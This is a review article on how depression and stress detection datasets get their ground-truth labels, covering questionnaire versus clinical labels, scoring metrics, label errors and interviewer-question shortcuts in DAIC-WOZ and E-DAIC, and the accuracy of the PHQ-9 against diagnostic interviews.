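# Ground-truth labels in datasets for detecting depression and stress

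## What a label stands for and how it is judged

AI systems for detecting depression and stress take speech, text, video or wearable-device signals as input and return a classification or a score. Researchers build nearly all of them by supervised learning. They collect examples, attach a label to each, and adjust a model until it predicts the labels. A label is the value assigned to a recording, a post or a person, and researchers also use labels to score the model's predictions. A study's ground truth is the set of labels it treats as correct, even if they are wrong.

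In remote sensing, ground truth is a measurement made on site to check an image taken from the air. Depression and stress cannot be checked this way because they are constructs, which researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) therefore finds no single ground truth that both the person reporting and the doctor assessing them would accept.

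### One person, six labels

A woman who has worked night shifts for a month might sleep badly, feel tired, have little appetite and struggle to concentrate nearly every day. On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores nine depressive symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), these four symptoms alone would give her 12 out of 27. A score of 10 to 14 is usually classed as moderate depression, and *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* (Khoo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a review of 184 studies, gives the same range. Her score would be high for the general population. Among 41,714 US adults in *The Average Patient* (2026), the mean was 3.32 and 9.33% scored 10 or more.

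A clinician then interviews her and does not diagnose depression. Both results can be right. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including either depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. She has four symptoms and neither of those two. Meanwhile, she posts cheerful photographs, and her wristband shows a raised heart rate.

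Her label in a dataset depends on who assigns it. A self-report label comes from the questionnaire. Her score of 12 is above the customary cut-off of 10, so she is labelled as depressed, while a study that predicts severity uses the 12 itself. Strictly, a score above the cut-off is a positive screen, which is a reason to look further. Papers do not always keep to this meaning. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) calls the same cut-off a "clinical diagnostic threshold" but also describes the resulting label as a screening result. A later section covers how often a positive screen goes with a diagnosis.

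Her label from a clinical assessment would be "not depressed". If the clinician also rated her on a scale such as the Hamilton scale (HAMD), she would probably still score some points for her sleep and appetite.

Researchers who work with social media often search public posts for stated diagnoses, such as "I am diagnosed with…", and count the writers as cases. This is a proxy label because it rests on a sign that researchers assume goes with the condition. She has written no such sentence, so she would be counted as a healthy control, if she were included at all. Under human annotation, outsiders read posts or watch clips and judge them, and her photographs would very likely lead them to label her healthy too.

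In laboratory studies of stress where the label is task-determined, the experimenter sets the label by choosing what the participant does. Every minute of a participant's heart-rate trace is labelled as stress if she is giving a speech in front of judges, while an identical trace is labelled as rest if she is sitting with a magazine.

Finally, a language model can produce the label. It would probably give her a low score based on her captions, and perhaps a high one based on a transcript in which she describes her nights. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared such ratings with real people's scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) uses simulated clients instead. A simulator writes the client's side of a counselling dialogue and fills in the client's PHQ-8, both from the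 same hidden description of symptoms. The dialogue and the PHQ-8 agree well, but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that the dialogues resemble those of real clients.

A system that called the night-shift worker depressed would thus score a hit against the questionnaire and a false alarm against the interview.

| Label | Who decides | Time span | What they observe | Usual signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
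| Self-report | The person | Two weeks (PHQ-9) or this moment (phone prompts) | Their own feelings and symptoms | Speech, video, text, wearables |
| Clinical assessment | A trained clinician | The current episode, often with history | Answers and behaviour in an interview | Speech, video, clinical notes |
| Stated diagnosis | The person posting | Any time in life | A sentence online | Social media text and images |
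| Human annotation | An outsider | The length of a post or clip | Words, face, voice | Text, video |
| Task-determined | The experimenter | Minutes | What the participant is doing | Wearables, sometimes speech or video |
| Model-generated | A language model | The length of the text | Words | Posts, transcripts |

The pairings in the last column depend largely on whether researchers can reach the people they study. Researchers who film an interview can give the participant a form afterwards, but those who download public posts usually cannot reach the users, as Khoo and colleagues point out, and must rely on what the posts contain.

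### State, expression and diagnosis

The time spans in the table differ by several orders of magnitude. A trait is a lasting tendency, such as being prone to low mood. An episode of depression lasts weeks or months. A momentary state may be over in minutes, and Epel, Crosswell and colleagues (2018) note in *More than a feeling* that an emotion can come and go within seconds. Problems arise when the label and the signal cover different time spans. If researchers attach a high depression score covering two weeks to every ten-second clip of an interview, they train the model to treat each clip as showing depression, including one in which the person laughs.

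Whether someone is labeled as having an episode depends partly on the date of the assessment. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) cites long-term studies in which people moved above and below the diagnostic threshold from week to week. Khoo and colleagues excluded from their review all studies that detected only stress or emotion, on the ground that such states do not by themselves amount to a diagnosis.

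People also don't always express what they feel. One study in the same review found that pulled lip corners and parted lips, both parts of a smile, were associated with depressive symptoms. Another described "smiling depression", in which people with depression may post more happy pictures than others do. An annotator looking for sad faces would miss people who smile despite being depressed. *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools* (2025) cites earlier work that found low agreement between what people report about themselves and how they behave.

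Filling in a questionnaire is behaviour too, and people sometimes do it carelessly or guardedly, so their answers are not a direct record of what they feel. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes an audit of 750 transcripts for contradictions between questionnaire answers and conversation, such as a user answering "not at all" to the question about sleep problems and then mentioning them in conversation. The paper also counts users who gave the same answer to all nine questions.

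A diagnosis is a clinician's decision that a pattern of symptoms meets written criteria. A person can be depressed without a diagnosis if nobody has examined them, and can still have the diagnosis years after the depression has passed.

### Why depression has no laboratory test

There is no blood test for depression. In the Nautilus essay *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a former member of the DSM's strategic committee writes that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, apart from certain proteins for Alzheimer's disease. The American Psychiatric Association set out how future editions of the DSM might use biological measures in a paper by Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of DSM*. The paper stressed that such measures are not ready for widespread use, according to KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists' Use of Biomarkers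 Could Open a New Window*.

Part of the reason is that "depression" probably covers several conditions that look alike but arise in different ways. Shani and Stade note that two patients with the diagnosis may not share a single symptom. The diagnosis requires five of nine criteria, so any two patients must have at least one criterion in common, but they can meet it with opposite symptoms, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much. A marker common to all patients with depression may not exist. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation and one of the better candidates, is high in only about 30% of them, according to Nautilus.

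In *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*, Jentsch, Burger and colleagues (2026) instead combined markers, measuring 34 substances in the blood and urine of 160 people with a diagnosis and 120 controls. Their score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.81, meaning that a random patient scored above a random control 81% of the time. When they built the score on two of their three cohorts and tested it on the third, the AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.72. Even those figures may be too high, because they used the same controls to build and test the score. The comparison was also easier than a doctor's task, because it set patients against healthy people, whereas a doctor has to tell depression from the conditions that resemble it. Accuracy that comes from leaving out the people in between is called a spectrum effect.

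A deeper limit is that the researchers had to take existing diagnoses as correct to test their markers, and those diagnoses rest mostly on what patients say. An outsider could check some of the DSM-5 criteria listed in *Beyond the Heart* by weighing the patient or noticing slowed movement, and low mood may satisfy its criterion by "subjective report or observation by others". Fatigue and a sense of worthlessness are hard to establish without asking the patient. A clinical label therefore adds a clinician's training, follow-up questions and judgement to self-report, but still depends on it. The section on clinical speech datasets discusses how well clinicians agree with one another.

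### Three things called stress

Stress is hard to label partly because the word can mean an event (such as a divorce or an exam), the body's response (such as a faster heartbeat, more sweat or the release of the hormone cortisol) or the feeling that demands exceed what one can manage. Epel and colleagues judge measures of these to be "at best loosely related".

A stressful event does not always cause a stress response. *Best practices for stress measurement* (Crosswell and Lockwood, 2020) reports that the Trier Social Stress Test, in which participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic before judges, evokes stress in the majority of participants, so a label based on the test alone is wrong for a minority. Responses to long-term stressors also vary. The paper cites a study of people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, in which carers who reported strain had 63% higher mortality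 than carers who reported no distress. A label based only on caregiving would have put both groups in the same class.

The bodily response does not identify the feeling either. Colman, Van Daele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, write that the correlation between the two is often modest and that movement and pleasant excitement produce similar signals. Climbing stairs could have raised the night-shift worker's heart rate. Some of the mismatch comes from measurement, since the body releases cortisol in pulses, which a five-point scale can hardly track. Some comes from the people answering, who may not want to appear weak or may not notice their own tension.

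A study has to say which of the three it labels, because none of them is the real stress that the others approximate. It also has to say what period the label covers. *Improving the language of stress* (Crosswell, 2022) criticised a survey question on feeling stressed that gave no time frame, so respondents could have been thinking of today or of their whole life.

### Reliability, validity and the usual scores

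A label's reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. Its validity is how far it captures the construct it is named after. In *OpenMHC* (2026), a project on data from wearables, 2,040 people answered a question about sleep disorder twice, about 35 weeks apart, and 92.2% gave the same answer both times. The paper adds that such consistency does not establish clinical validity, since people can repeat the same mistake. Low reliability does, however, limit validity. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a scale with a reliability of 0.64 can have a correlation of at most 0.80.

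Content validity, one of several kinds of validity in psychology, concerns how fully a measure covers a condition. The PHQ-9 covers all nine DSM-5 criteria and the PHQ-8 covers eight, though both leave out other symptoms that Shani and Stade mention, such as self-dislike and low libido. Labels on social media posts can cover the criteria far less well. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used language models to look for the nine criteria in posts that already had severity labels. In one dataset, DepSeverity, the models found none of the criteria in most posts. The models may have missed some, but if they didn't, the labels in that dataset reflect something other than the criteria.

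Discriminant validity is a measure's ability to distinguish its construct from related ones. If a depression scale correlates at 0.75 with another depression scale and at 0.72 with an anxiety scale, it is hardly specific to depression. Shani and Stade cite evidence that depression questionnaires may capture general distress.

Criterion validity is agreement with a reference standard, which is the best measure available. For depression, the standard is usually a semi-structured diagnostic interview, in which a trained clinician asks set questions, probes further and decides whether the person meets the criteria. Suppose clinicians interview 200 people and find that 40 are depressed. A questionnaire flags 50 of the 200, including 30 of the 40 who are depressed. It misses the other 10 and correctly leaves 140 people unflagged, so it agrees with the interview for 170 people. The commonly used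 scores all summarize these same results.

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases flagged | 30 of 40 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases left unflagged | 140 of 160 = 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are true cases | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| Kappa | Agreement corrected for chance (1 perfect, 0 chance) | (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57 |
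| AUC | Chance that a random case scores above a random non-case (0.5 is guessing) | Say 5,440 of the 6,400 possible pairs = 0.85 |
| Macro-F1 | Balance of missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes | (0.667 + 0.903) / 2 = 0.785 |

The 0.65 in the kappa row is the agreement expected by chance. The questionnaire flags 25% of people and the interview flags 20%, so if their results were unrelated, they would agree in 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of cases. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and this correction matters most when one answer is rare. In *OpenMHC*, repeated answers agreed 98.5% of the time for diabetes and 93.1% for high blood pressure, but the kappas were almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.83. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement on diabetes.

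The F1 score for a class is twice the number of correct predictions of that class, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors. For the depressed class, this is 60 / (60 + 20 + 10). Macro-F1 reveals failures on the smaller class that accuracy can hide. A model that called all 200 people healthy would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.44.

Positive predictive value needs the most care because it depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. Jentsch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which general practitioners recognised depression with a sensitivity of 50.1% and a specificity of 81.3%. If 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, doctors with those rates flag about 50 of them and 168 others, so only 23% of the flagged patients are true cases. If half the patients were depressed, 73% of those flagged at the same rates would be true cases.

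### How 45 text datasets got their labels

Published datasets use a mix of these kinds of label. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 datasets of free text from sources other than the large social networks, such as interviews, clinical records, essays and support forums. Of these, 33 cover some form of depression. The reviewers sort the labelling into three groups: clinical instruments, self-report scales, and manual or contextual labelling. For depression alone, the clinical group includes two editions of the DSM, two of the World Health Organization's ICD, the HAMD and another severity scale. The self-report group includes at least seven questionnaires. In the third group, some teams report kappa for their annotators, while one labelled its texts by searching for words such as "depression". The review also includes datasets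 of song lyrics and Babylonian tablets, whose compilers mention no labelling technique.

Most of the papers do not explain the choice of instrument, and a few do not make clear how the data were labelled. The name of an instrument also does not always show who used it. The review lists a dataset of posts from an Arabic psychological forum under the DSM-5, the PHQ-9 and another self-report scale. The posters may have filled in the PHQ-9 themselves, which is self-report, or someone else may have used its questions as a checklist for their posts, which is annotation. These two methods produce different errors.

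Puspo and colleagues conclude that the techniques can complement one another and "collectively serve as gold standards". It is reasonable to call them complementary, because a clinician's rating and a patient's own account together give more information than either alone. But it does not follow that they are collectively gold standards. The questionnaire and the interview gave the night-shift worker opposite labels, and a keyword search would have labelled her without measuring anything about her. If two models each reach 80% accuracy, one against HAMD scores and the other against keywords, they are doing different tasks.

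## DAIC-WOZ: questionnaire scores attached to recorded interviews

DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz), the dataset that researchers in this field use most, consists of 189 recorded interviews from the University of Southern California. Each interview is labeled using the participant's score on a questionnaire, the PHQ-8. The night-shift worker would count as depressed in this dataset because all 12 of her points come from questions that the PHQ-8 shares with the PHQ-9.

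*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a systematic review (Fisher et al., 2026) that collected 131 performance estimates for models that detect depression from language, 73 of which came from DAIC-WOZ or a related dataset. A fault in the DAIC-WOZ labels could therefore affect more than half of these estimates.

### How the researchers built the corpus

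*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the wider corpus, which was designed to support the diagnosis of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and was also used to develop a computer agent that interviews people. Participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. In the "Wizard of Oz" part, they talked to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a person in another room. Ellie had a fixed list of 191 prompts, including questions about sleep, requests to say more and "uh huh". The interviews lasted 7 to 33 minutes.

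Researchers who sign the licence receive the audio, a transcript of both speakers and measurements taken from the video, such as gaze direction, head position and facial muscle movement. The team withheld the video itself for ethical reasons.

The labels became a benchmark through the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a yearly competition. In *AVEC 2016*, Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016) attached one PHQ-8 score to each recording and based the yes-or-no ground truth on "the severity of self-reported depression". A score of 10 or more put a person in the depressed class. The official split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (comparing and adjusting models) and 47 for testing. Because the organisers withheld the test labels, many later teams reported results on the 35 development interviews instead.

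In DAIC-WOZ, 57 of the 189 participants (30%) screen positive on the questionnaire, about three times the share in the large US sample described earlier. A positive predictive value calculated on this corpus would therefore be too high for the general population.

Participants completed the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie, according to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* and *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The two AVEC papers describe the labels but don't give the order of events. The order matters because an interview about bad memories could change how a person fills in a form. Since the form came first, the conversation cannot have influenced the score, but the form may have made people think about symptoms before they started talking.

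In *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019) released an extended version, E-DAIC, with 275 interviews and 73 hours of recordings. In the 86 added interviews, software ran Ellie without a human operator. The organisers wanted to know whether this made a difference, since an operator might steer the conversation towards situations in which signs of depression are easier to observe. They put 163 interviews in the training set and 56 each in the development and test sets. All the test interviews use the autonomous Ellie, while the other two sets mix both kinds, so the interviewer in testing differs somewhat from the one in training. E-DAIC's transcripts were produced by speech recognition and include only the participant's speech.

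### Scores of 10 or more with a negative flag

The files contain both the PHQ-8 total and a separate flag for the depressed class, which should follow from the total. Patapati (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*, found a mismatch for participant 409, who has a total of 10 but a negative flag. Patapati also listed nine sessions with faulty recordings or transcripts. Two contain long interruptions, one caused by a research assistant's phone. Three transcripts lack the interviewer's words, and four are out of sync with the audio.

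Patapati repaired these faults by hand. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) left out all ten sessions in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* Li, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected participant 409 and kept all 189 people in *ParaCalib*. The three papers' results for "DAIC-WOZ" can therefore rest on slightly different people and labels.

One wrong flag in 189 hardly matters, but E-DAIC, the newer release, has many more. In *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health*, Ali, Fouda and colleagues (2024) found 20 participants who scored 10 or more but had a negative flag. Fifteen of them, including participant 409, have identification numbers from the original 189 interviews. But *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* reports only one wrong flag among those 189 people and five among the 86 newer ones. So 14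 people seem to have a correct flag in the older release and a wrong one in E-DAIC, for the same questionnaire answers.

Only 86 people in E-DAIC score 10 or more, so a team that uses the supplied flags trains its model to treat almost a quarter of the positive screens as healthy. The errors also distort testing. A model that placed all 275 people on the correct side of the cut-off would appear to raise 20 false alarms when measured against the uncorrected flags, and its macro-F1 would be 0.91 instead of 1.

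Some papers probably still use the wrong flags. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports about 3.2 healthy participants for each depressed one in E-DAIC. That ratio matches the uncorrected flags (209 to 66), whereas the scores give 2.2 to 1 (189 to 86). *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) lists the same 20 errors but swaps the corrected class sizes, reporting 189 people as depressed and 86 as not depressed.

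### One point apart, in opposite classes

Even a correct flag omits most of the information in the PHQ-8 score. Ali and colleagues counted the E-DAIC participants in each PHQ-8 band.

| PHQ-8 total | Participants | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 122 | Not depressed |
| 5–9 | 67 | Not depressed |
| 10–14 | 43 | Depressed |
| 15–19 | 33 | Depressed |
| 20–24 | 10 | Depressed |

The two score bands on either side of the cut-off contain 110 people, or 40% of the corpus. Two of these people could give identical answers to seven questions and differ only on sleep, with one sleeping badly on "several days" and the other on "more than half the days". If their totals were 9 and 10, they would have opposite labels, and the person with 10 would have the same label as someone who scored 24.

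Models cannot measure severity finely enough to separate such people. Two systems in Ali and colleagues' summary of earlier work missed the true PHQ-8 total by 3.8 and 4.1 points on average. Valstar and colleagues calculated that guessing the average score for everyone misses by 4.74 points on the training and development interviews. Their baseline systems did worse, with errors between 5.36 and 5.88 points on the development interviews.

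The questionnaire answers can also conflict with the interview. Zheng and colleagues had three clinically trained annotators search the transcripts for evidence of each PHQ-8 symptom. Annotators could depart from a participant's answer when the conversation clearly contradicted it, for example when someone described trouble concentrating that they had not reported on the form. The team still used the original yes-or-no labels as the target for its models. The annotators could see the questionnaire answers, which probably made them more likely to agree with those answers.

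### Depression or general distress

Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist, a self-report scale of trauma symptoms. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between its scores and PHQ-8 scores in the original 189 interviews, so with few exceptions the same people score high on both.

This could have several causes. The two conditions often occur together in people who have lived through trauma, and the corpus includes veterans. Both questionnaires also ask about poor sleep, poor concentration and loss of interest. Or they may both largely measure general distress, as Shani and Stade suspect depression questionnaires do.

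The corpus provides little evidence for choosing between these explanations. A model trained on the PHQ-8 labels might respond mainly to signs of trauma, or to distress of any kind, and still be almost as accurate. To tell the difference, researchers would need many people who score high on one scale and low on the other, but the corpus has few of them because the two scales have a correlation of 0.84. High accuracy on DAIC-WOZ is therefore weak evidence that a model detects depression specifically. It is more cautious to say that the model detects distress, the term used in the corpus's name.

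### How Ellie's questions give the label away

Several of the best published results on DAIC-WOZ came from models that used Ellie's lines as well as the participant's. Their developers argued that the questions supply context for the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected that models could infer the label from the questions. They trained one version of each model on the participant's words alone and another on Ellie's alone.

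They used a Longformer, a language model built to read long texts, and a graph network, which represents words and interviews as linked points. The graph network gives each word a probability of belonging to the depressed class, so researchers can see which words it relies on. On the 35 development interviews, the Longformer had a macro-F1 of 0.72 with the participant's words and 0.84 with Ellie's, while the graph network had 0.85 and 0.88. The score rose to 0.90 when they counted a person as depressed only if the graph network using the participant's words and the one using Ellie's both classified the person that way. This was then the highest score for any model using only text from this corpus.

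Ellie's lines can predict the label, even though she never describes the participant's symptoms, because some of her questions depend on the participant's history. After the middle of the interview, she may ask whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks follow-up questions from her fixed list, such as how long ago they were diagnosed and whether they still go to therapy. If they say no, most of these questions don't apply. Transcripts of people with a past diagnosis therefore contain certain sentences, always worded the same way, that most other transcripts lack. These people are also more likely to score 10 or more now, so a model can use those sentences as a shortcut and still do well.

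Two further results support this explanation. When Burdisso and colleagues gave the Longformer only the second half of Ellie's lines, it did as well as with the whole interview (0.84), but with only the first half its score fell to 0.60. The words the graph network relied on most were also concentrated in the questions about past mental health, whereas the version trained on participants used words from all parts of the conversation. In interview 381, the participant reports no therapy since their teens and a diagnosis at about the age of ten, which is poor evidence about the two weeks that the PHQ-8 covers. The network relied on just four of Ellie's questions in this interview. They did not include the question about the diagnosis itself, which Ellie also asks people who answer no.

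A past diagnosis is relevant, and a clinician would also want to know about it. But the operator chooses Ellie's next question after hearing the participant's answer, so a model that uses Ellie's lines relies on the operator's reaction. The model would lose this advantage if the interviewer asked everyone the same questions.

### Where the shortcut holds and where it fails

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and extended it to E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus of 116 people whom clinicians had classed as depressed or healthy. It also reported results for the official test sets, which the 2024 study had not used. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

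| Data | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
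| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The most striking result is for ANDROIDS, where a model given only the interviewers' words classified participants almost perfectly, although the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. The explanation must differ from the one for DAIC-WOZ, because the questions that distinguished the groups were about family, the past week and work. Evidently the interviewers spoke differently to patients and to healthy people, or the transcripts differed in some other way. Watawana and colleagues had to use speech recognition to transcribe the interviewers in ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, and speech recognition can insert words into silence. One of their E-DAIC excerpts has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", which is almost certainly such an error. These errors could vary with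 how a participant speaks.

The evidence on DAIC-WOZ is weaker than the 2024 study suggested. On the same development interviews, the Longformer's advantage from reading the words of Ellie, the interviewer, instead of the participant's shrank from 12 points to 2. On the test interviews, it did much better with the participant's words (0.68 against 0.53). The graph network still did slightly better overall with Ellie's words, but its F1 for the depressed class was slightly lower with them (0.54 against 0.56). On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer did better with the interviewer's words, while the graph network's F1 for the depressed class was higher with the participant's (0.47 against 0.33). The shortcut clearly exists in the transcripts, but how much it inflates a result depends on the model and on which few dozen people are in the evaluation set.

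Scores in the table also generally fall from development to test data. The graph network that read participants' words dropped from 0.85 to 0.59 on DAIC-WOZ, and the one that read Ellie's dropped from 0.88 to 0.62. Teams choose their settings using the development results, which inflates those results. Kang and colleagues scored 0.804 on development data and 0.669 on test data. Li and colleagues re-ran five earlier speech-based systems and got test scores between 0.51 and 0.58, although their own new system reached 0.72.

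Leaving out Ellie's words may be only a partial remedy. Kang and colleagues cite the Idiap work as their reason for keeping her words out of their text model. But their best single model on the development set used the timing of the conversation, including how long Ellie speaks and pauses on average. Follow-up questions change what Ellie says, so they could change these averages too. The participant's words also still include the answers to her questions about diagnosis and therapy.

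### Three tests of the benchmark

Ishikawa and Duke, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used four tests, which they call probes, to check how these systems are evaluated. Probes A, B and D concern E-DAIC. Probe C, which tests transfer to other corpora, belongs with the clinician-labelled speech datasets.

In Probe A, the researchers tested how well a model does when its score does not depend on one small test set. They trained their model 275 times, each time leaving out one participant and testing it on that person. This also prevents leakage, in which recordings of the same person end up in both the training and the test data and the model can score higher by recognising the speaker. A review that Ishikawa and Duke cite found leakage in at least 6 of 66 studies and could not rule it out in another 16.

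Their model combined the participant's words with a rating from a language model that had read the whole conversation. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.723, the highest they knew of for this kind of test on E-DAIC. It found 54 of the 86 positive screens and raised 34 false alarms. The rating alone had a lower macro-F1 (0.686) but a higher AUC (0.825 against 0.768). Adding the participant's words therefore improved the yes-or-no decisions but made the ranking of participants worse, so a paper could present either version as better by choosing which score to report.

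Patapati reported a much higher F1 of 0.86 on DAIC-WOZ, also testing on one left-out person at a time. But Patapati tuned the model's design before that test, apparently on the same interviews, and gave GPT-4 both sides of each transcript, including Ellie's follow-up questions. Either choice could have raised the score.

In Probe B, Ishikawa and Duke tested whether the official E-DAIC split can show which of two models is better. They built 96 models from different combinations of signals and learning methods, then ranked them by cross-validation on the 219 training and development participants and again by performance on the 56 test participants. No model was in the top three of both rankings. The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the test set, and the best model on the test set came 41st in cross-validation.

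They then drew thousands of random samples from the 56 test participants, with repeats allowed, to see how much the ranking depended on who was included. The winning model came first in only 32% of the samples, and its plausible rank ranged from 1st to 19th. The change to an autonomous interviewer in the test set may explain part of the mismatch between the two rankings, but it does not explain the resampling result, because all the samples came from the test set. A lead of a few points on this split is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

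In Probe D, Ishikawa and Duke tested what text models respond to. They used a language model to score passages of each participant's speech for how much they dealt with symptoms of depression, then compared a text model's output for symptom-heavy and symptom-light passages from the same person. The predicted probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-heavy passages. An audio model's output barely changed (−0.004).

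Because each person served as their own comparison, differences between people cannot explain the gap. The gap does depend on how the language model sorted the passages, and a different sorting might make it larger or smaller. A model is also not defective because it reacts when someone describes hopelessness or sleepless nights, since a clinician would do the same. But the result does change what a high score means. Participants reported their symptoms on the PHQ-8 and then described some of them to Ellie, so a text model that predicts PHQ-8 scores from those descriptions may not have found any subtler sign of depression in how people talk. The audio model's steadiness is not evidence of such a sign either, since a model that had learned nothing useful would be just as steady.

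### The case for predicting a screening score

Predicting a PHQ-8 score is a reasonable task in itself because every participant answered the same eight questions, the scoring rules are public, and another team can repeat the measurement on new people. Kang and colleagues defend their use of the corpus by stating that the labels are self-report screening scores, not diagnoses, and they call the task depression screening throughout. Zheng and colleagues also present the target as a label derived from screening, and Li and colleagues refer to a "depression-label" group rather than to depressed participants. Valstar and colleagues defined the ground truth similarly in 2016.

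Working out a PHQ-8 score from an interview saves no time, because the questionnaire takes a few minutes to fill in and the average E-DAIC interview takes about 16. A system that does this would be useful mainly where people do not fill in forms, such as in ordinary phone calls or medical appointments. DAIC-WOZ contains no such conversations, and Probe D suggests that a text model would do worse in them if nobody mentioned symptoms.

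The defence also fails when a study uses a model to make a diagnosis and then checks that diagnosis against the questionnaire. Patapati told GPT-4 to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, apply the DSM-5 and decide whether the patient had depression, then scored the system's output against the PHQ-8 cut-off. Under this scoring, a correct DSM-5 answer about the night-shift worker would count as an error.

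## Questionnaire scores compared with clinical diagnoses

A person can screen positive on a questionnaire but not be diagnosed with depression. The more often this happens, the less a model trained on PHQ scores can reveal about clinically diagnosed depression. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) combined 100 studies in which 44,503 adults filled in the PHQ-9 and also had a diagnostic interview. The interviews identified major depression in 4,541 of them (10%).

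### The PHQ-9 against three kinds of interview

Negeri and colleagues collected each participant's score from the original researchers, because published papers often give accuracy only for the cut-off that did best. This let them calculate sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off from 5 to 15. Participants had the interview within two weeks of the questionnaire. The team excluded people recruited in psychiatric settings or because they already had symptoms of depression, since screening is meant to find unrecognised cases. The spectrum effect should therefore be smaller than in studies that compare known patients with healthy controls.

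The reference standard was a semi-structured interview in 47 studies, a fully structured interview in 20, and the MINI in the other 33. In a fully structured interview, an interviewer without clinical training reads out fixed questions and makes no clinical judgement. The MINI is a short scripted interview designed to be over-inclusive. The table gives the results at a cut-off of 10, except for the AUC, which covers all cut-offs.

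| Interview | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured | 11,234 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Fully structured | 17,167 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| MINI | 16,102 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The same questionnaire appears to miss 15% of cases when checked against semi-structured interviews and 36% when checked against fully structured ones. Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the fully structured interviews, which produce a diagnosis of depression for many people whom a clinician would not diagnose. Those with mild symptoms tend to score below 10 on the questionnaire, so they count as cases it missed, even though the error is in the interview diagnosis.

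Sensitivity and specificity also vary widely between studies. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) estimated from the pooled results that a further study using a cut-off of 10 might plausibly find a sensitivity of 0.40 to 0.98 and a specificity of 0.59 to 0.96. Treatment accounts for a little of the variation. When Negeri and colleagues included only people with no current mental health diagnosis or treatment, specificity rose to 0.89, which suggests that some people in treatment still score 10 or more without meeting the criteria. The PHQ-8, which supplies the labels in DAIC-WOZ, performs almost identically to the PHQ-9.

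### Cut-offs chosen from the data

A lower cut-off finds more cases but also produces more false positives. Against semi-structured interviews, a cut-off of 5 has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.53, while a cut-off of 15 has a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.96. The sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest at 10, but Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose a cut-off on that basis. A clinic with few staff for follow-up assessments might reasonably prefer a higher cut-off.

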